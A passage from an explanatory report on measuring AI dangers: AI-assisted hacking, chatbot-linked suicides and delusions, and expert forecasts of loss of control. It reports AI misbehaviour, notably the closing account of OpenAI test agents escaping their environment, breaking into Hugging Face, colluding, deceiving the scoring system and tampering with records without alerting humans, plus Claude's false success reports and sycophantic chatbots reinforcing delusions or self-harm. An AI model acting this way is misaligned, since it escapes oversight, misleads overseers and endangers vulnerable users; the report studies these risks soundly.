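The researchers suggest that AI mainly helped beginners get started. This help would matter if it made more people persist, but the trial was too small to settle the question once the researchers divided participants by skill.

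Meanwhile, real attackers had begun using AI. *5 Takes on Mythos* points out that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had discussed this danger in largely hypothetical terms. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic said that AI did 80–90% of the work, but that the group broke into only a few targets and Claude's reports of success were sometimes false.

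Records like this confirm that the danger exists, but they can't show how many of the break-ins would have happened without AI, since skilled state hackers were succeeding long before chatbots. They are also incomplete, because a company can see how people misuse its own service but not what they do with an open model on their own computers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in hacking ability. It withheld the model from the public but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Critics suspected exaggeration, much as they had with GPT-2 in 2019, but this time outsiders could check more of the claim.

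Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, distinguishes the skill of finding software flaws from the skill of exploiting them. Exploiting means working out how to use a known flaw to crash or take control of a program.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploitation into a single index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI also found problems with some of the comparisons behind sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Some used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

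The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, heavily checked software that many programs rely on, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that weren't real. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain is unclear because earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. A fair test would give old and new models the same budget and the same unexamined code.

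AISI also tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. But AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

So Anthropic was right that its model was much better at exploiting flaws, but the evidence that it improved as much at finding them is weaker. Neither result measures how many extra attacks an open release would have caused.

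Defenders have used the same abilities. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Both organisations were Anthropic's partners, so their praise deserves some caution. Still, fixing a flaw stops attackers from using it, and a head start gives defenders time to install the fix before someone else finds the flaw. Defending against biological threats is slower, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

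### From evidence to safeguards

Developers have responded differently to the two dangers. For biology, Anthropic keeps real-time filters on its models even though no trial has shown a beginner producing a weapon. For hacking, it first limited who could use the model. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's plan for biology gives qualified defenders a kind of head start through special access.

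The trials also give some evidence on whether safeguards work. In RAND's hacking trial, half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Those models were from mid-2025, and participants who didn't mention difficulty may still have had some. Even so, a company that relies on filters should test them with people trying to get past them.

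Governments have mostly responded to the evidence by asking for more. Britain's AISI tests new models and commissioned the RAND trial. Céline Gounder, a physician, objects that Anthropic blocked its five worrying cases voluntarily, without legal guardrails. That slightly understates California law. SB 53 covers AI help with weapons of mass destruction, though it mainly holds developers to safety frameworks they write themselves. Gounder also finds gaps in the screening of synthetic DNA orders, a check that could stop an attacker whichever AI model they had used.

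## Counting harms that have already happened: chatbots and self-harm

Researchers staged harmless attacks to learn whether AI helps attackers, but they can't ethically give suicidal people an unsafe chatbot to see what happens. Families have already reported deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots, so an obvious way to judge this danger is to count the cases. Two public records of AI harms provide such counts, but their totals depend on who reports a case as well as on how often harm occurs.

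### How a death becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database collects public reports, mostly news stories, which editors sort into incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Twenty articles about one death count as one incident, and a later lawsuit over the same death doesn't add another. A chatbot's false answer usually doesn't count if nobody relied on it.

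Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. This is usually easy to answer when a self-driving car hits a cyclist, but in a suicide case it is the question in dispute. An entry about a suicide therefore records a public allegation that a chatbot played a part, and the editors don't claim to have settled whether it did.

The other record comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models pick out events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards). In early December 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and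 hazards. One was an investor's warning about human extinction, and two appeared to describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The software groups articles for four days after an event and is likely to treat later articles as a separate event, so news of a lawsuit filed a year after a death can look like a second death.

Neither record can include a death that nobody has publicly connected with a chatbot. Some families never see the conversations, and others want privacy. Atherton and McGregor warn that English-language stories, wealthy countries and prominent companies are probably over-represented, and that a lack of entries doesn't show that no harm occurred.

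### Why a count can rise

Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for the first ten months of 2025 exceeded that for all of 2024. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media attention.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities: how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how much of the harm gets reported. Suppose use triples, harm per use halves and the share of harm that reaches the news quadruples. The count rises sixfold (3 × 0.5 × 4), although harm has risen by only half. The share reported can also fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, suggests that journalists lose interest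 in individual cases as AI becomes routine, and that this probably outweighs the effect of greater attention.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these quantities for American conversations about suicide and self-harm. They counted a reply as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
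| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The number of OECD entries rose nearly tenfold, but most of the 77 were duplicates or general stories about the danger. According to the estimates in the last two rows, total harm grew while the share of conversations with a harmful reply fell from 60% to about 33%.

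The estimates in the millions are probably much too high. They appear to rest on error rates from OpenAI's tests, which the company made deliberately difficult and says don't represent ordinary traffic. The downward trend is more believable, because newer models did better on such tests. Even so, Mengesha and colleagues' own model gave only a 59% probability that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, and a 10% probability that both were rising. The remaining 31% was inconclusive.

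### From one family to eight states

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and the *New York Times* reported his story. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to argue that a long relationship with a chatbot can end in harm even if no single message looks dangerous.

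In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. Journalists were also reporting on adults whose chatbots had endorsed their delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. The press called this "AI psychosis", though it is not an established diagnosis. Delusions are one symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality.

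The companies changed their products while disputing the blame. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. It began sending some conversations showing acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In court, OpenAI denied that it had caused the Californian boy's death. It said he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several families' suits, including Garcia's, so no court will decide whether the chatbot caused those deaths.

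On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports that Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and that the company faces dozens of private suits.

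OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all predate it. The states doubt that the new version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that some of the version's protections didn't work as intended.

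The states are using consumer protection law, which is largely about whether a company misled its customers. They could win by showing that OpenAI overstated ChatGPT's safety, without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death. A victory would therefore provide little evidence of how many people chatbots have harmed.

### Deaths that would happen anyway

Some people who use chatbots will die by suicide even if chatbots have no effect on them. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of about 850 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2025, with about 18% of them, or 153 million, in the United States. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the national suicide rate at about 14 per 100,000 people in 2023. If these US users died by suicide at the same rate, about 21,000 would die each year (153 million × 14 ÷ 100,000), or more than 400 a week. This estimate is rough, partly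 because users' ages differ from those of the general population.

So many people die by suicide that some will have discussed it with ChatGPT shortly beforehand, whatever effect ChatGPT has on suicide risk, so a journalist or lawyer who looked for such a case would find one.

The calculation assumes that chatbots have no effect and can't test that assumption, so it doesn't show that they are harmless. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 210 more Americans would die each year, many times the number of known cases, and a 1% decrease would prevent about as many deaths. Neither effect would be noticeable in the national total, which has changed by more than 1,000 from one year to the next.

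A better test would compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, but the two groups are hard to match. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for help with their mental health, and almost half of those in severe distress do. People who confide in a chatbot would therefore have a higher suicide rate than other people even if the conversations had no effect.

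Surveys have the same problem. Roy Perlis and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* in January 2026 that American adults who used generative AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Depressed people may use AI more, so the survey can't show that AI made anyone depressed.

### What OpenAI sees in its own data

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of people active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 850 million users, that is nearly 1.3 million people a week. It also estimates that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups.

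Software flagged these users, and OpenAI acknowledges that some flags are false. If the software flags 1,500 users in a million, and wrongly flags one ordinary user in a thousand, about 1,000 of the 1,500 flags are mistakes. The software may also miss people who hint at their intentions.

OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% isn't obviously higher than one would expect from the population. A federal survey found that 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023. Weekly and yearly figures aren't directly comparable, but these two suggest that OpenAI mostly measured distress that people already had when they came to ChatGPT. That makes the quality of ChatGPT's replies important.

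OpenAI reported that its October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians who compared replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the October version than from GPT-4o, an earlier model, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. These results are decent evidence of improvement, but OpenAI chose the tests and defined the right answers.

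An outside test of slightly older models found more uneven results. In a study published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the most dangerous questions, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on those of intermediate risk. The researchers asked each question on its own, so the test couldn't show whether safeguards weaken over months of conversation, as several families allege.

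### A trial and a hospital's records

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI reported the largest early trial of chatbots and loneliness in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to leave them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

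Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and this result attracted the most attention. But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether people would have been better off without one. The trial also wasn't designed to study suicide.

The best clinical evidence on delusions comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the team classified 28 patients (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. In 64% of these cases the chatbot seemed to worsen existing symptoms, and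 in 21% the delusion was about the chatbot. The chatbot rarely seemed to trigger new symptoms.

Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, so delusions about AI aren't enough to show that a chatbot contributed. Of the patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers think people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are looking for explanations of confusing experiences.

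The researchers also noted that 24 of the 28 cases appeared after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, or agreeing with and flattering its users. That period made up about 57% of the study, so an even spread would have put 16 cases in it. Sycophancy may explain the excess, but far more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had started asking about chatbot use.

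The true number at the hospital could be well above 28, because doctors can record only what patients mention. It could also be lower, because the team used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated. The hospital's patients may also differ from other people. Still, the study makes it unlikely that chatbots account for a large share of psychosis among people in care, and it gives good reason to worry about a small group.

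Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports an analysis of chat logs in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The users were already delusional, so the logs support the idea that chatbots amplify delusions but don't show how often chatbots start them.

### Deaths that chatbots may prevent

Incident databases don't record people who felt better after talking to a chatbot. If chatbots talked ten people out of suicide for every one they encouraged, the databases would include only the person who was encouraged.

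There is some evidence that chatbots can help. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 30 students (3%) credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. These were self-reports, and the study had no comparison group.

Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave it to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among users with depression had fallen by 51% on average, significantly more than on the waiting list. The trial shows that a chatbot can help, but it doesn't establish that general-purpose chatbots do, because clinicians had helped write the conversations that trained Therabot, and staff monitored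 its messages and could step in.

### What a few cases can prove

A handful of cases is sometimes enough to identify a cause. In 1961 doctors in Australia and Germany linked the drug thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies. These defects were otherwise so rare that even a small cluster needed an explanation. Suicide is common enough that a cluster of cases among hundreds of millions of chatbot users could occur without a shared cause.

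The families' cases were still valuable because they gave OpenAI and outside researchers a specific problem to look for. In long, intimate conversations, a chatbot could agree too readily, and tests of single questions could easily miss this. Anecdotes like these can reveal a new harm early, but they can't measure its size, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well or how many deaths went unnoticed.

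OpenAI and its rivals hold much of the missing information. Under strict privacy rules, independent researchers could link conversation records to death records and compare people who showed similar distress but received different replies. OpenAI has changed its default model several times, which makes this comparison easier. If deaths among distressed users fell after a safer model replaced a more agreeable one, but didn't fall among similar people who used other services, that would be good evidence that the replies affect the risk of death.

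### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators acted without waiting for such a study. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243, which Garcia campaigned for, took effect in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California requires such reminders, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the operator knows are minors. It also lets people sue over violations that injure them.

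The crisis procedures address part of the problem, since many people do tell chatbots that they are thinking of suicide. The procedures are cheap and would be worth having even if chatbots had never caused a death. But a referral may not help much if the chatbot keeps agreeing that life is hopeless, and OpenAI says ChatGPT had already referred the Californian boy many times.

The reminders seem less well targeted. There is little sign that people were harmed because they mistook a chatbot for a human, and someone who believes an AI has chosen them for a mission already knows it is an AI. Neither law specifically requires operators to address delusions or to test how their models behave over hundreds of messages. Such tests, with published results, would more directly address the mechanism that the families and the Vanderbilt researchers describe.

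From July 2027, California's operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. The number could rise because more people are in distress, because the software detects distress better, or because more people use chatbots. The law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have, and researchers would need that figure to tell these explanations apart.

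## Estimating dangers without a track record: loss of control

AI systems have never permanently escaped human control, so researchers have no cases to count, as they do for deaths that followed conversations with chatbots. Informed people disagree enormously about how likely such an escape is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a loss of power or collapse from which humanity never recovers.

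Analysts who want to narrow that range break the danger into steps, look for evidence on each one, and ask well-informed people to judge what the evidence doesn't settle.

### Four links in a chain

The argument that a loss of control could end in catastrophe has four links, and each one assumes that the earlier ones hold.

| Link | Claim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agents | Companies build AI agents that outperform people at most things that bring power, such as research, hacking and persuasion | Partial: agents work for days on hard technical projects and cooperate in large groups, but people still do many things better |
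| Different goals | Some agents pursue something their developers did not intend | Partial: agents cheat on tests and break rules to do it, but nobody has shown that they keep a harmful goal from one task to the next |
| No correction | People fail to notice, or notice and fail to fix it | Partial: companies have discovered some escapes late, but have then been able to stop them |
| Large-scale harm | The agents gain enough control to kill or permanently disempower most people | None |

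The second link does not require malice. Developers shape a model's goals by rewarding results that score well in training, not by writing the goals line by line, and a model can learn to raise its score in ways nobody wanted, much as a pupil can learn to cheat. The third link follows partly from the second, because an agent that people correct is less likely to achieve its goal, so hiding from correction is useful for almost any goal.

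AI researchers seem to find a mild version of the second link more believable than a dangerous one. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers in 2023 how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Of those who answered, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The only trait that the typical respondent rated below an even chance was "take actions to attain power".

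### Multiplying the links

If catastrophe requires all four links to hold, its probability is the product of the links' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier links have held. Three imaginary forecasters show how much this product can vary.

| | Capable agents | Different goals | No correction | Large-scale harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.05% |
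| Moderate | 70% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Worried | 90% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 35% |

The sceptic and the worried forecaster differ by at most a factor of eight on any link, but their totals differ by a factor of about 700. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates the same effect with a scenario that sets one probability at 50% and three others at 1% each, for a total below 0.01%. The forecasters may have made several moderately different judgements, but someone who hears only the totals might think that one of them must be ignorant or dishonest.

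Multiplying the average probability of each link gives the wrong answer if the links aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that controlling advanced AI is a very hard problem. If it is hard, each of the last three links has a 90% chance of holding, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each link therefore has a 50% chance overall, and a forecaster who multiplies these averages gets a 12.5% chance that all three hold (0.5³). The correct figure is 36.5% (half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³), nearly three times as high, because a hard problem makes all three links likely to hold.

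Dependence can also lower the total. Suppose agents have a 50% chance of misbehaving, and companies supervise them carelessly 80% of the time when agents behave well but only 20% of the time when they misbehave, because visible misbehaviour frightens people into taking care. Companies are then careless half the time overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a 25% chance that misbehaviour and carelessness coincide, but the true chance is 10% (0.5 × 0.2).

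The estimate also depends on the number of links. Ten links at 80% each multiply to 11%, so an analyst can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough links. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but he argues that an average misleads when the uncertainty about each link spans several orders of magnitude. For example, someone might think there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The average is about 5%, although this person doesn't think the true risk is 5%. The average is still the right number for calculating expected deaths, but because the two cases are so far apart, it would be valuable to find out which one is true.

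### What 2,778 researchers said

Surveys are one source of the figures for individual links, and of the totals that people quote without laying out a chain. Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of this kind, with 2,778 respondents who had recently published at leading AI venues. Some of them answered one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

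They gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that future AI advances would cause it. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%.

That last result is odd because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers can't all be right. Describing a specific route to extinction probably made extinction easier to imagine.

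Wording had a much larger effect on the same researchers' timelines. Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116.

Only 15% of those invited took part, and the researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Many may not know the arguments well, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about the risks gave higher figures. This may be because learning the arguments makes researchers worry, or because researchers who are already worried are more likely to read about them.

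These estimates don't conflict with the finding that only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, since that survey didn't ask how likely they thought it was.

### Forecasting tournaments and panels

Tournaments give people more time and a reason to be accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. They wrote out their reasons, argued in teams, and could win money for persuading others.

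The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so they rewarded people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. This works if careful thought leads people towards the same true answer, but it also rewards people who all make the same mistake.

The AI experts' median estimate was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The experts may have been unusually worried. According to comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out.

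Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, so we can check the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard that month. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. People's accuracy on these questions also had almost no relation to how much long-term risk they expected, so we can't use these results to decide whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

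In May and June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face breach, the Forecasting Research Institute's newest panel answered a question about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answer for two futures, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

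| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, caused by AI advances | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
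| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | The same | 10% |

These figures estimate different risks, so they can't be read as a trend. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is more likely than extinction, and disempowerment might kill nobody. The panel's question also covers people who use AI as a weapon.

The public considered smaller disasters less likely than experts and superforecasters did. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

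Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to the format in which people give them. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) describes a survey in which the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, the second group also saw examples of very unlikely events, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Specialists who had already settled on a figure would presumably shift less, but if their answers fell even tenfold, an estimate of 3% would become 0.3%.

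### Why debate changed so little

Four months of argument in the tournament barely changed either side's views. In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the concerned forecasters who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention from policymakers rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

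Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. They differed on what to assume before looking at any evidence. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They also distrusted arguments with many steps, so another argument of that kind would not persuade them.

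The two sides disagreed less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether something terrible will happen this century, and whether it will be as bad as extinction or collapse.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the tournament's result. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Participants also complained that written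 comment threads were a poor way to settle complicated questions, but the 2023 project included video calls and did little better.

### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government should justify a probability before restricting people's freedom because of it. They consider three possible ways to justify a probability of extinction from AI and reject all three.

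We have neither past cases nor a reliable theory from which to estimate the risk of losing control of AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, but AI has never taken over before. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would not help. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, points out that such a count would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but only from today's AI, not from the systems people fear. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have seen many small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and future machines will behave.

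That leaves personal judgement, which would be acceptable if forecasters could show they were good at this kind of question. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they can't. If two forecasters both knew the true probability of everything, but one never gave a figure below 1%, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better under a common scoring rule. A forecaster could therefore overstate rare dangers a thousandfold without anyone being able to prove it.

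Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research or forecasting. The estimates might instead be too low, for reasons such as the superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor set such reasons aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict AI.

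Defenders of forecasting reply that a government can't avoid estimating. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and halves the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.2% (half of 0.2% of $10 trillion is $10 billion). A government that rejects the rule because nobody knows the risk is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%. One reader of the essay argued that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably make things worse.

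The reply is right that there is no neutral choice, but it doesn't make any of the numbers more accurate. In the example, a minister only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 0.2%. The tournament's experts and superforecasters would both put it above, although their medians differ by a factor of eight. The 2023 sceptics, at 0.12%, would put it below. Someone also has to estimate how much the rule would help, which may be just as hard.

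Forecasters who inform policy also have to state what they assume people will do. A 1% estimate might mean that the danger is small, or that the forecaster expects governments to respond in time. In the second case, a government that did less because the estimate was low would make the estimate wrong.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts give more than one number. He imagines a die on which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which he calls belief. As many as four sides might have one, so the plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. If asked for a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

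Similarly, an expert who estimates a 25% chance of catastrophe could have strong evidence on both sides, or could have almost no evidence and find a quarter of it worrying. A policymaker should want more research in the second case. Lohn's method would show the difference, but the policymaker would still have to decide what to do while the research is under way.

### Small failures as evidence

If the chain is sound, weaker versions of its links should appear before a catastrophe does. Researchers call these signs precursors, and they include an agent that deceives its developer in a test, or escapes from its test environment and does little damage. A precursor is evidence of the danger only to the extent that it would be less likely if the danger were not real. An AI system's arithmetic mistakes are not such evidence, because they would happen whether or not advanced AI could escape control.

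The most important precursor so far came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a test of hacking skills. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face contacted the police before it knew whose agents they were.

OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their findings on 26 August, according to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without authorisation over seven days. Their report, summarised by Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes efforts lasting several days to deceive the test's scoring system, including attempts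 to tamper with records. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model* notes that more than half of the agents joined the attack and none alerted a human.

The breach is good evidence for weak forms of the first three links. The agents were capable enough to break into a real company, they did something their developer had not intended, and OpenAI did not stop them for days. The breach is much weaker evidence for the strong forms. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get a better test score, and nothing in the findings shows a plan to gain lasting power. People also regained control. The breach provides no direct evidence for the fourth link, large-scale harm.

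### A warning shot or a badly locked door?

Many AI safety researchers see the breach as a warning shot. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this warning shot "might be the last one we get". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked Booth what people should expect of much more powerful models if a company can't contain this one. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, and Anthropic had disclosed in April that one of its models had gained unauthorised access. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

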